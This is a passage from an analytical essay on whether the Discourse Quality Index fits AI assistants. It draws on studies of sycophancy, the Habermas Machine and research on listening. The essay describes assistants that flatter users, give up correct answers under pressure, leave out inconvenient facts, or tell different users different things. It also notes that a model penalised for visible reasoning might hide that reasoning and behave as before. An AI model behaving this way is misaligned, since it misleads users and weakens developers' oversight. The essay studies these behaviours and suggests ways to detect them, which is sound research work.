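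In the theory, Steenbergen and colleagues say that demands deserve respect "at least as long as they can intersubjectively be seen as justified", meaning that people with different points of view could see a justification for them. The proposal to take the vote away from people on benefits probably fails that test, since they have little reason to accept it. But the coding instructions leave out this condition, so a coder who follows them literally gives the proposal the same consideration as one about parking.

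The exception would be easy to add to the instructions but hard to apply fairly. A driver with a disability might say that nobody could justify the car ban to her. If the developer agreed, its assistant could treat the ban's supporters with contempt without lowering its score. Such a judgment by researchers affects their results, but a developer's affects how an assistant talks to millions of people about their politics.

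A narrower exception would suspend the demand score only when a proposal excludes people from the decision itself, because such a proposal breaks the theory's own rule that participation must be open. This would cover the voting example but not the car ban. However, it would not cover a proposal to bar a religious minority from renting flats in the centre, so a developer would still have to judge the substance of some proposals.

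### What sycophantic assistants do to people

A score that rewards flattery could do harm, because flattery can do more than irritate people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found more serious effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared advice from 11 models with advice from people and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. When the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

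In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their behaviour or disapproved of it. After eight rounds, people with the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people with the disapproving one, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Because every participant got either approval or disapproval, the experiment cannot show whether the affirming chatbot was worse than no advice at all.

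In another of their experiments, 804 people each read one reply to an imagined conflict, and the researchers varied the reply's verdict and tone. The verdict affected people's judgments, but a warm, human-like reply had about the same effect as a neutral, machine-like one. Affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the verdict's effect.

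*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused the change in views, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Participants also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so people are unlikely to notice the problem and complain.

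The main evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and judging an economic policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before some of the decisions but not others.

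The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when that consideration supported the person's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the reverse. When instructed to be more sycophantic, the chatbot had a weaker effect, but choices still ended up no further apart than without a chatbot.

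This conflicts less with the political experiments than it may seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models, only from some that were explicitly sycophantic or the opposite. People's leanings on how to divide three dollars may also have been easier to shift than their political views, which they are more likely to have defended for years. The most plausible explanation for the convergence is that the chatbot was informative despite its flattery. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against the person's leaning, and on questions with a correct answer it made people slightly more accurate.

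### Would a respect score detect sycophancy?

These experiments support an argument for making respect toward counterarguments a standard for assistants. An assistant that flatters an opponent of the car ban without giving any argument for the ban would fail this standard, which requires it to tell her what the counterarguments are. If one-sided information is what hardens people's views, then requiring the other side's case addresses a part of sycophancy that is more harmful than compliments.

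The defence applies mainly to the bottom of the scale, where coders separate replies that ignore counterarguments from those that mention them. The higher codes depend on the speaker's attitude. Cheng and colleagues' result on tone suggests that attitude may have little effect on what users believe, although they varied the chatbot's warmth and not its treatment of opposing arguments.

Even the rules for the lowest score need changing for private conversations. In parliament, opponents raise the counterarguments. A user alone with an assistant may mention none, and a one-sided reply then goes unscored instead of getting a 0. A developer could solve this by telling coders to treat the main arguments in the public debate as if someone had raised them.

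The score is harder to defend when the assistant disagrees with the user. The relevant counterargument is then the user's own, and she has already stated it, so the assistant can raise the score just by complimenting it, as Harman complimented Lait's. The effect on an overall score depends on the weight given to respect, which is close to zero in AQuA, an automated score from 2024.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that a general-purpose AI judge was not very good at recognizing empty compliments. Given one reply with excessive praise and one without, GPT-5.4 ranked them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own measure, which takes account of what the user's contribution deserved, reached 92%.

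Asking users how respectful the assistant was would be worse. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. They rated the most sycophantic version 4.47 out of 5 for respect and the version told to put accuracy before agreement 3.66, even though that version was also told to remain respectful. It may have sounded curt, or people may have taken disagreement itself as disrespect. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, but in either case a developer who used the ratings as a reward would discourage candour. Enríquez and colleagues raise the same concern about user satisfaction, since users may prefer validation to challenge.

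The ordinary version was rated about as highly as the two sycophantic versions, which is somewhat reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. People seem to dislike being contradicted more than they want extra flattery.

Coders would also miss an assistant that gives in under pressure, because they score each speech separately. Naveed and Fain tested their four versions on factual questions while a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong or alternative answer. The accurate version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, and the most sycophantic version did so 8.7% of the time. In the car-ban conversation, an assistant might recommend the plan and the shopkeeper might respond, "I still think it's idiotic." If the assistant then says, "Fewer accidents would be a real benefit, but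 you're right, vote against it," that reply gets a 3 for respect toward counterarguments.

Changing one's mind is acceptable in deliberation. René Rhinow scored near the top of Steiner and colleagues' scale for withdrawing a proposal, but he had heard a reason to withdraw it. An assistant that gives in to the shopkeeper has heard no new reason, because she has only repeated herself. A developer can look for this behavior by changing the user's stated opinion and comparing the replies. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a simple example in which a chatbot is likely to agree both when asked whether films are getting longer and when asked whether they are getting shorter.

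## Constructive politics and the search for agreement

An assistant that gives in to the shopkeeper reaches agreement with her only by dropping its own advice. The DQI's indicator for constructive politics instead gives higher scores to agreement based on a proposal that both sides might accept.

### Three codes and 56 zeros

| Code | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, positional politics | Holds to a position and attempts no compromise | Every speech in the 1998 House of Commons debate |
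| 1, alternative proposal | Makes a mediating proposal that belongs to another agenda | In 1996, Representative Campbell opposed a higher US minimum wage and proposed a larger tax credit for low earners |
| 2, mediating proposal | Makes a mediating proposal that fits the current agenda | In 1997, Michael Foster wanted to ban hunting with dogs, but proposed an exemption to help Welsh sheep farmers |

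Campbell's proposal shared the other side's aim of raising low incomes. It gets a 1 because the House of Representatives was not debating the tax code. If the House had been, the proposal could have received a 2. The difference between a 1 and a 2 therefore depends on the agenda, not on how good a proposal is or how likely opponents are to accept it.

The two coders of the 1998 debate agreed on this indicator for all 56 speeches, but they gave every speech a 0. They would have agreed equally well if both had entered 0 without reading the debate. Because the codes did not vary, Steenbergen and colleagues could not calculate kappa for this indicator, and they had to take their examples of the higher codes from other debates. The result shows at most that both coders could recognise a debate without mediating proposals, not that they would agree on which proposals mediate or on whether one deserves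 a 1 or a 2.

### Is agreement a good aim?

Steenbergen and colleagues take the aim of consensus from the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who wrote in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) that "ideal deliberation aims to arrive at a rationally motivated consensus". People accept such a consensus because the reasons convince them. Habermas ties a norm's validity to its acceptability, so speakers who never look for terms others could accept are not really looking for a valid norm.

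This supports consensus better than it supports compromise. People who reach a rational consensus are convinced by the result, while people who compromise may all still think their own proposal was better. Steenbergen and colleagues reasonably settle for attempts at compromise, but a coder who awards a 2 has usually found an offer of compromise rather than the conviction that the theory's argument was about.

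The political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects the aim of agreement altogether. She holds that conflict is a permanent part of politics, that no rational consensus can include everyone, and that deliberative democrats neglect passions and group loyalties. She explains her "agonistic" alternative in Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*. Opponents treat each other as adversaries, not enemies. They fight each other's ideas hard but never question each other's right to defend them, with no promise of consensus. An MP who tells the other side, "I will oppose this bill to the last vote, and you have every right to campaign for it," meets Mouffe's standard but scores 0 for constructive politics.

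Defenders of open conflict also worry about who benefits from compromise. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that deliberative projects should work with parties, trade unions and social movements, so that existing conflicts over inequality come into the open. A score that rewards mediation would tend to favour people content with small changes, and a campaigner who refuses to compromise on a serious injustice would lose points even if she were right.

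Habermas's position was less demanding than the dispute suggests. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. On this reading, he did not require a discussion to end in agreement, but he asked people to be open to it, since otherwise they would only be trying to impose their views. Someone can be open to agreement without having a compromise to propose. Other theorists value lasting disagreement as long as people understand its sources, which is closer to what the Deliberative Reason Index measures.

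It therefore seems best to treat a mediating proposal as something that can improve an assistant's reply, without marking down every reply that lacks one. The DQI does not allow this, because it assigns the same lowest code to a stubborn speaker and to one who had no good compromise to offer.

### Mediation, halfway points and neutrality

Foster's proposal shows how mediation differs from neutrality, moderation and splitting the difference. He strongly wished to ban hunting with dogs, but he considered the sheep farmers' need to control foxes. His exemption would have let dogs drive foxes out of cover so that people could shoot them quickly. This met the farmers' complaint and kept most of the ban, whereas splitting the difference might have meant allowing hunting for half the year.

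Suppose that the council is still drafting the car ban and the shopkeeper asks what she should say at a public meeting. An assistant could give her any of these replies:

- **Mediation:** "Ask them to ban cars but make the station car park free for the first hour. Your customers can still drive most of the way, and the centre gets its cleaner air." This gets a 2.
- **Splitting the difference:** "Ask them to ban cars on alternate days." This also gets a 2.
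- **Moderation:** "Oppose the ban, but say that it only goes a little too far." This gets a 0.
- **Neutrality:** "There are good arguments on both sides." This contains no demand, so coders leave it unscored.

A ban on alternate days would confuse drivers and might satisfy nobody, but under the instructions, a proposal only has to mediate and fit the agenda. The ban is also much easier for an assistant to come up with than the car park, which requires knowing something about the city and thinking about why her customers drive. An assistant can propose doing half of something in almost any dispute. AQuA also includes solution proposals among its features, so a developer who used it would need to check whether the proposals solve anything.

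### When meeting halfway is a mistake

Some disputes are about facts. Suppose a sound survey found that 20% of shoppers in the centre arrive by car, while a leaflet against the ban gives the figure as 80% without a source. An assistant that settles on 50% is wrong, though it may seem fair to both sides. Coders would give a 2 to a proposal based on that figure, such as building enough parking for half of all shoppers, but they would not reward the figure itself, because a claim about shoppers is not a demand. If nobody had done a survey, a better proposal would be to count the shoppers before deciding.

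A compromise over a basic right can be worse. To the user who wants people on benefits to lose their vote on the car ban, an assistant could suggest that those people's votes count for half instead. This mediating proposal fits the agenda and scores 2, while an assistant that insists on equal votes scores 0.

Neither side of the dispute over consensus would defend that result. People on benefits have little reason to accept half a vote either, so the rule fails Habermas's test. Mouffe excludes from the contest those who reject the basic consensus on which pluralist democracy rests, and equal voting rights are plausibly part of that consensus. But a developer should not forbid compromise whenever someone mentions a right, because some compromises over rights are reasonable, such as a city asking a protest march to avoid the street outside a hospital.

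The shopkeeper's original question is also difficult because she wants advice from the assistant and is not negotiating with it. If she opposes the ban and the assistant favours it, a compromise between them might be to abstain, which would address neither her concerns nor anyone else's. The people she might need to compromise with are the ban's supporters, who are not part of the conversation.

A mediating proposal can still help her if she can act on it. The car park idea is useful before the public meeting. If she faces a yes-or-no ballot next week, the idea belongs to another agenda and would score 1 at most, and she would still need to know how to vote. An assistant that said "Vote against it, because the old bridge can't bear the extra traffic" would answer her question but score 0.

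### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does work between the parties to a dispute. It is the leading example of an AI system that researchers trained to write statements a divided group will endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A typical round had five participants and lasted about 15 minutes:

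1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model uses the opinions to write a set of candidate group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, reads each participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The researchers chose a rule under which very similar candidates do not split the vote.
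5. The participants rank leading candidates themselves, read the winner and privately write criticisms of it.
6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements by the same method. The participants rank these too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The researchers trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on the participants' rankings. When they tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement.

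Like a chatbot trained on users' ratings, the Habermas Machine selects for predicted approval, but it has to account for several people who disagree. A statement that flatters one of them will probably lose the votes of others. The system does not use the DQI or separately check whether a statement gives good reasons or proposes anything.

### What the experiments found

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups and had one member of each write the group statement. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. Its statements averaged 126 words against the mediators' 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters thought the machine's statements were clearer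 and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Criticism improved the statements. In the three main experiments, participants chose the revised version over the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might prefer a revision just because they have put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but only one version of the system received them. Participants ranked that version's statements higher.

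The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scored 60 points and a unanimous group scored 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one of the main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Seeing other people's opinions was not enough to cause this convergence. When 372 people rated each other's written opinions without a mediator, their groups ended up as divided as before. But those people did not talk to each other, so the comparison does not show that the Habermas Machine works better than a discussion. Groups also showed signs of similar convergence when they had preferred a human mediator's statement to the system's. The benefit may therefore come from having a mediator, human or AI, who consults everyone privately.

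Tessler and colleagues tested whether a system that maximises approval would side with the majority. They converted the opinions and statements into numbers that represented their position between agreement and disagreement. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which matched minorities' average share of the divided groups (29%), and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

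On the same measure, 96% of the statements fell within the range of their group's opinions. The researchers reasonably describe this as compromise, but the measure cannot distinguish splitting the difference from mediation. For example, "ban cars on alternate days" and "ban cars but make the car park free" could fall at the same point between support and opposition.

The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Its members discussed nine questions over three weeks. On five of the questions, different groups tended to move in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not move. The shifts did not match any bias in the statements, which is some evidence that the system was not steering people.

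### What critics replied

Some of the criticism concerns the Habermas Machine's name. According to an essay quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Habermas had not given Google permission to use his name and was "horrified" by the project. Tessler and colleagues chose the name because, in their summary, Habermas proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Palomo Hernández thinks this misreads Habermas's view of consensus.

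The more important objection is that the participants never argue with one another. They write two short texts and evaluate two sets of statements, all in private. Palomo Hernández says this leaves the deliberating to the machine, and he and Oleart call the result "deliberation without citizens". The shopkeeper could tell the system that her customers come by car, but no supporter of the ban would answer her, and she could not question one.

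Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, adds in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect, trust or understand each other better. A group might endorse careful wording and remain as hostile as before. He also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they believe a machine is neutral.

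Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) concede in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that private mediation may lose the trust and empathy that people develop face to face, and that a policy may be harder to carry out without them. But they argue that people may speak more honestly when nobody in the group can judge them. Participants in the original experiments often said that they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. This is encouraging, but reports of learning are weak evidence that participants understood their opponents.

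They have a better answer to the charge that the system must manufacture agreement. Their definition of common ground can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which helps people decide what to discuss or vote on next. They also regard the statements as proposals that participants can reject. But Palomo Hernández is right that the system is built to find whatever wins the most support. It will report a disagreement when participants prefer that statement to the alternatives, which may not be when the disagreement matters most.

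### Facts, minorities and larger groups

The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) includes an example on whether we live in a golden age of democracy. One participant complained that loud minority groups impose their views on everyone else. The Habermas Machine's statement presents this complaint as the group's own view that "the loud voices of minority groups" overshadow democracy, which could offend people outside the group. A version built by prompting a language model begins by calling the idea of a golden age "complex and contentious", which is so vague that it would offend almost nobody.

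Blandness may become a bigger problem as groups grow. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that a system seeking the approval of thousands of people could write short statements with little substance. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each group, and then combining the results in stages. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. The method has not been tested, and a minority view could still disappear gradually as the system combines the results.

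Minorities have no firm protection in the original design either. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that minorities influenced the winning statement only on average across the experiments, so a particular minority might have had no influence. The paper proposes a voting rule that guarantees minority groups some influence and lets them avoid the statements they dislike most. Because the guarantee concerns how the system counts preferences, it would not help people whose preferences the reward model predicts badly. Tessler and colleagues think this could happen to people who write in non-standard English. The rule also would not stop participants from exaggerating their opinions to move the statement closer to their views.

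*Habermolt* (2026) automates more of the process by giving each user an AI representative that writes and ranks candidate statements for them. The aim is to spare participants the work that systems like the Habermas Machine still require, which is to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This saves time, but participants no longer read a statement that includes other people's views and decide whether to accept it. Flechtner thinks that people give the outputs of such systems more weight than the evidence about language models' reasoning justifies. His criticism applies more strongly here than to the original Habermas Machine, in which people did the final ranking themselves.

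A developer could use the simulated election in an ordinary assistant. A model would predict how supporters and opponents of the car ban would each rank several possible replies, and the assistant would send the one that ranked best across both groups. This would discourage it from flattering the shopkeeper, since the ban's supporters would rank such a reply low. They might also rank the warning about the bridge low, even though it is true.

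## What the index leaves out and whether it fits an assistant

The DQI's seven indicators describe what a speaker says, not whether the speaker means it. Discourse ethics also requires sincerity, which Steenbergen and colleagues define as the absence of deception in expressing intentions. They left it out because they expected coders' guesses about politicians' true preferences to introduce large errors, possibly systematic ones. For example, a coder might mainly doubt the sincerity of politicians she dislikes.

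The gap also weakens the remaining indicators. Respect, like courtesy, can be a formality. Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues (2010) point out in *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* that some upper chambers have very strong norms of civility.

### Whether motives matter

Some theorists think the index loses little by leaving out sincerity. The political theorist Dennis Thompson holds that "actual arguments are what matter, not motives". If a councillor opposes the car ban because he secretly owns a car park, his warning about the old bridge may still be correct, and engineers can check it. Habermas suggested that courts work similarly, since their procedures make arguments count whatever the lawyers intend.

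Bächtiger and colleagues worry more about this. They discuss a model by David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen in which three jurors all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Each has privately seen one piece of evidence. Two of them will convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while the third thinks two are enough. The first two report evidence of guilt, but the third juror's evidence points to innocence. If he admits this, the others will acquit, so he lies and they convict. He means well, but Bächtiger and colleagues object that he has imposed his own standard on the other jurors without their knowledge or consent.

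An assistant could do the same. If its training has made it favour the ban because of road deaths, it could avoid mentioning the weak bridge so that the shopkeeper reaches the same conclusion. Thompson's argument works best when other people test what a speaker says, so it gives the shopkeeper little protection in a private conversation.

### Sincerity in an assistant

A politician has preferences about the ban, but it is unclear whether an assistant has any. For a related reason, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, are wary of language models' statements of feeling, such as "I'm so angry right now", which seem to presuppose a speaker capable of anger. Whether the assistant truly wants the ban may therefore have no answer. It is more useful to ask whether it gives the same facts to people on both sides, whether its stated reasons are the ones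 that produced its advice, and whether it makes claims that contradict information it has.

Consistency is the easiest of these to test. A developer can send the same question once from the shopkeeper and once from a cyclist. The assistant's advice may reasonably differ, because their interests differ, but what it says about the strength of the bridge should not. If it warns the shopkeeper about the bridge but tells the cyclist to vote for the ban without mentioning the bridge, it has probably picked its facts to suit the listener. A coder of speeches has no comparable test, because nobody can rerun the 1998 debate with Harriet Harman facing a different opponent.

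Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes "she dislikes the plan, so find points against it" and then gives the bridge as the reason for its advice, the developer can see a mismatch that a parliamentary transcript would not show. But the written reasoning may omit what actually determined the answer, and a model penalised for such sentences in training might stop writing them but otherwise behave as before.

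Internal activity is harder to use. Researchers can train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model represents a statement as true, then look for replies that contradict the prediction. But the classifier may have learned something else, such as how often people make the statement.

Developers are therefore better placed than coders to catch some kinds of insincerity, particularly telling different people different things. Finding no inconsistency proves less, because an assistant that leaves the bridge out of every conversation is still consistent. Outsiders can repeat the comparison of replies, but must rely on the developer for anything about the model's internals.

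Bächtiger and colleagues suggest ways to test people's sincerity, some of which suit assistants better than others. One is to have participants rate one another's truthfulness and compare their ratings with those of trained coders. Users would be poor judges of an assistant's truthfulness, since participants in the persuasion experiments hardly noticed inaccurate claims. Another test is to measure whether group members respectfully challenge doubtful claims, as in cross-examination in court. For an assistant, a developer could have a second model ask why it mentioned the bridge and what would change its advice.

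### Listening

A speaker can be sincere without listening to anyone else. The DQI uses responses, mainly to counterarguments, as evidence of listening. Scudder objects in *Measuring Democratic Listening* (2022) that this treats people who do not respond as if they had not listened. One councillor may think hard about the shopkeeper's objection and say nothing, while another may answer it from a script without considering it.

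Scudder's alternative is the Listening Quality Index. Because listening happens inside the listener, the index relies on observable signs, combining existing measures with new ones. It arranges them on a *lexical* scale, an idea borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, which puts the requirements in a strict order of priority. A listener who misses a basic requirement cannot make up for it by doing well on a more advanced one. If the scores were added together instead, a warm tone could compensate for not having read the message.

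Grancea and Ţuţui (2025), in *Scaling Up Good Listening*, adapt the scale to online discussions that use AI to include large numbers of citizens. Their three levels are:

1. **Receptive listening:** people take in what others have contributed and signal that they have done so.
2. **Responsive listening:** they ask for details and respectfully address the content of the arguments.
3. **Apophatic listening:** they set their own categories aside for a while, and may revise their ideas as they search for common ground.

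Grancea and Ţuţui use these levels to judge whether a platform's design encourages good listening, not to score individual speeches, but the levels are also useful for thinking about an assistant. The shopkeeper's words are always part of the assistant's input, so signs of reception such as a "seen" mark would mean little. At the responsive level, the assistant might ask whether her customers drive because they carry heavy goods or because no bus runs from their villages. At the apophatic level, it would not assume that she opposes environmental policy just because she called this plan idiotic, since she may want cleaner air and think the council has chosen the wrong streets.

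Coders using the 2003 DQI do not score clarifying questions, so the question about buses earns no credit. This is a serious omission for an assistant, which often cannot give good advice until it knows more about the person asking.

A developer can also test listening by changing what the user says. If deleting the shopkeeper's sentence about her customers doesn't change the reply, the assistant may have ignored the sentence, or it may have considered the point and found it too weak to matter. Scudder's standard, as Grancea and Ţuţui explain it, is due consideration, which does not require every contribution to change the outcome. One unchanged reply is therefore weak evidence, but an assistant that gives the same reply whatever the shopkeeper tells it is not listening.

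In *Listening as Power in Political Communication*, Scudder and Neblo treat listening and ignoring as acts of political power. That description fits an assistant with many millions of users quite well, because if the assistant habitually misses the point of complaints from people who write badly, it disadvantages all of them at once.

### Who benefits from formal reasons?

The index also has no code for humour, tone of voice or gesture. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Sammy Basu's view that humour can make a debate more open.

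The political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young made a more fundamental criticism. Sanders argued that many disadvantaged people do not speak the way deliberative theory idealises, so the ideal suits a privileged few. Young refused to equate reasonable debate with "polite, orderly, dispassionate, gentlemanly argument". She observed that academics are good at a measured tone that commands authority, and that this tone can itself be manipulative. Both wanted deliberation to include other kinds of speech, such as testimony, storytelling and rhetoric.

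Suppose the shopkeeper tells the public meeting, "Keep the street open. When the roadworks closed it last spring, I had to let Rosa go after nineteen years." A consultant then says that the ban will reduce accidents and noise, and explains how. Under the 2003 rules, a strict coder would give the consultant a 3 for level of justification and the shopkeeper a 1, because she offers an illustration. The council may still have learned more from her.

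Defenders of deliberation have several replies. Young herself did not want stories to replace arguments, and thought that citizens should still ask one another for reasons. In his later political theory, Habermas accepts every form of communication as material for deliberation, but relies on reasoned discussion to sort defensible claims from the rest. The political theorist John Dryzek would admit stories and rhetoric if they coerce no one and connect the particular case to something more general. Rosa's story meets the second condition if other shops would also have to dismiss staff.

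Bächtiger and colleagues count stories as part of deliberation if they supply information or perspectives that the group would otherwise miss, give a hearing to people at an unfair disadvantage, or build trust and respect. In their proposal, stories would often come early and the group would later weigh the arguments more formally. At least one stage should meet the strict Habermasian standard. This seems right, because a parent whose child was in an accident on the same street also has a story, and the council can't decide what to do from the two stories alone.

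But the later stage still favours people who are good at formal argument. If the consultant dominates it, the shopkeeper loses her influence even though she has been heard. The proposal therefore addresses the complaint that stories go unheard better than the complaint that fluent speakers win.

### What DQI 2.0 changes

The revised index, DQI 2.0, addresses part of this criticism. It keeps the classic standards and adds codes for whether a speaker uses a personal story or experience and whether the speaker asks a question. In the version for citizens' discussions, one scale for respect toward other participants' arguments replaces the separate scales for demands and counterarguments. It also reverses the two lowest codes, so disparaging an argument now scores lower than ignoring it. An assistant that called the council's case for clean air nonsense would therefore score lower than one that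 never mentioned it, whereas the original index scored it a point higher.

Researchers applied this version to Europolis, a deliberative poll on immigration and climate change that brought citizens from all 27 EU member states to Brussels in 2009. They checked only whether each person met a standard at least once during the discussion, since ordinary citizens can't be expected to meet it every time they speak. Some participants did well on every component. Working-class participants from central and eastern Europe, and to a lesser degree from southern Europe, scored lower than others. Some traditionally disadvantaged groups also spoke for less time, despite the presence of trained facilitators.

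These results fit Sanders's and Young's worry, but they have two possible explanations. Working-class participants may have had less practice in giving reasons, or the index may still undervalue the way they give them. Scores from the same index can't show which explanation is right. People with low scores changed their opinions about as much as people with high scores, so a low score was not simply a sign of a closed mind.

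Including the storytelling code in an assistant's reward would be a mistake. An assistant has never run a shop or dismissed anyone, so rewarding it for citing personal experience would encourage it to invent some. An invented story, such as one about a grandmother who ran a bakery on a street like the user's, could be very persuasive. A developer should instead assess whether the assistant recognises the argument in a user's story, which is not trivial. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes how models geared to the form of parliamentary debate can misclassify sermons and oral testimony.

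An assistant could also help the shopkeeper turn Rosa's story into a formal argument before the meeting. She might welcome the help, since it gives her some of the consultant's advantage. Young's followers could fairly reply that she would still have to argue the way the consultant does. The assistant should at least offer to help her tell the story well.

### From a chamber to a private conversation

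The DQI was built for members of parliament, who have a constituency, a vote and formally equal colleagues, and who make demands as part of their job. An assistant has no constituency or vote, and it may explain something without making any demand. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that an assistant has no right to free speech, and that people need not tolerate its supposed opinions as they would a fellow citizen's. They want developers to build assistants that show the qualities of democratic discussion and stay within its limits.

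Seen in this way, the indicators fare differently.

| Indicator | Does it survive? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | No | Nobody interrupts the assistant. Coders could judge whether it leaves the user free to question it and decide |
| Level of justification | Yes | Coders would also score explanations that contain no demand |
| Content of justifications | In part | A user's own interest would count as a proper reason, alongside effects on others |
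| Respect toward groups | Yes | Little, and it matters more because the groups are usually absent |
| Respect toward demands | In part | Coders would consider both sides' demands and make an exception for those that exclude people |
| Respect toward counterarguments | In part | Coders would include arguments that nobody in the conversation raised, and reward answers over compliments |
| Constructive politics | Only sometimes | It would apply when the user can act on a proposal |

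The change to the content of justifications has some support within deliberative theory. Bächtiger and colleagues report an argument by Jane Mansbridge and others that self-interest belongs in deliberation because it is informative. A group that excludes it may settle on a version of the common good that overlooks somebody. The city needs to know about the shopkeeper's takings, so an assistant that steered her away from mentioning them would not help anyone deliberate.

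Inequality is harder to fix. The assistant writes faster than the shopkeeper and has read far more, but she knows her street and has to live with the result. Steenbergen and colleagues concede that the DQI does not capture unequal access to a discussion, which matters less in parliament than elsewhere. It also misses unequal knowledge and fluency. A reply can score well on every indicator and still leave her feeling that she has no right to disagree.

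The number of users creates a different problem, because one assistant may advise a large part of a city's voters. Fleuß, Helbig and Schaal (2018) argue in *Four Parameters for Measuring Democratic Deliberation* that a political system's deliberative quality is more than the sum of the quality of its parts, because the parts affect one another. A hundred thousand replies could each give two complete reasons and a fair counterargument, but public debate might narrow if these were always the same. A developer would need to examine the replies together, because an average of their scores would not show this repetition. The developer could also measure how users talk afterwards instead of how the assistant talks.

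### Different ideals for different conversations

Even a well-adapted DQI would suit only some conversations. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that no single yardstick can assess everything an assistant says. A statement of fact succeeds if it is true, while advice should also serve an end that the listener has reason to pursue. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, which ask speakers to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. What these require depends on the purpose of the conversation, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe ideals for three domains:

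- **Scientific discussion** aims to explain, predict or control things. Its ideals include fit with the evidence, coherence, simplicity and accurate prediction, which sometimes conflict.
- **Democratic discussion** aims to manage differences and let people cooperate. Its central ideal is civility, in the sense of communicating respect, tolerance and consideration.
- **Creative exchange** aims at original work and self-expression. Truth matters much less here, and so may civility in private.

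The car ban can involve all three. If the shopkeeper asks what load the bridge can carry, she needs an accurate figure, and expressing respect for both sides of the debate would waste her time. If she asks how to vote, the DQI is relevant. If she asks for a rude song about the council, including the council's best argument would make the song bad, even though it would earn the assistant a good DQI score.

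Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect many conversations to cross these boundaries, and mention political satire as an example. The scheme is hard to apply in such cases because someone has to decide which ideal governs. The rude song becomes propaganda if the shopkeeper prints its invented accident figures on a leaflet. A user could also call any request fiction to escape the stricter rules. The shopkeeper's question about voting is partly a request for private business advice, which belongs to none of the three domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the domains as illustrations, so a developer could add one for advice that gives more weight to the user's own goals.

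### Who agreed to this standard?

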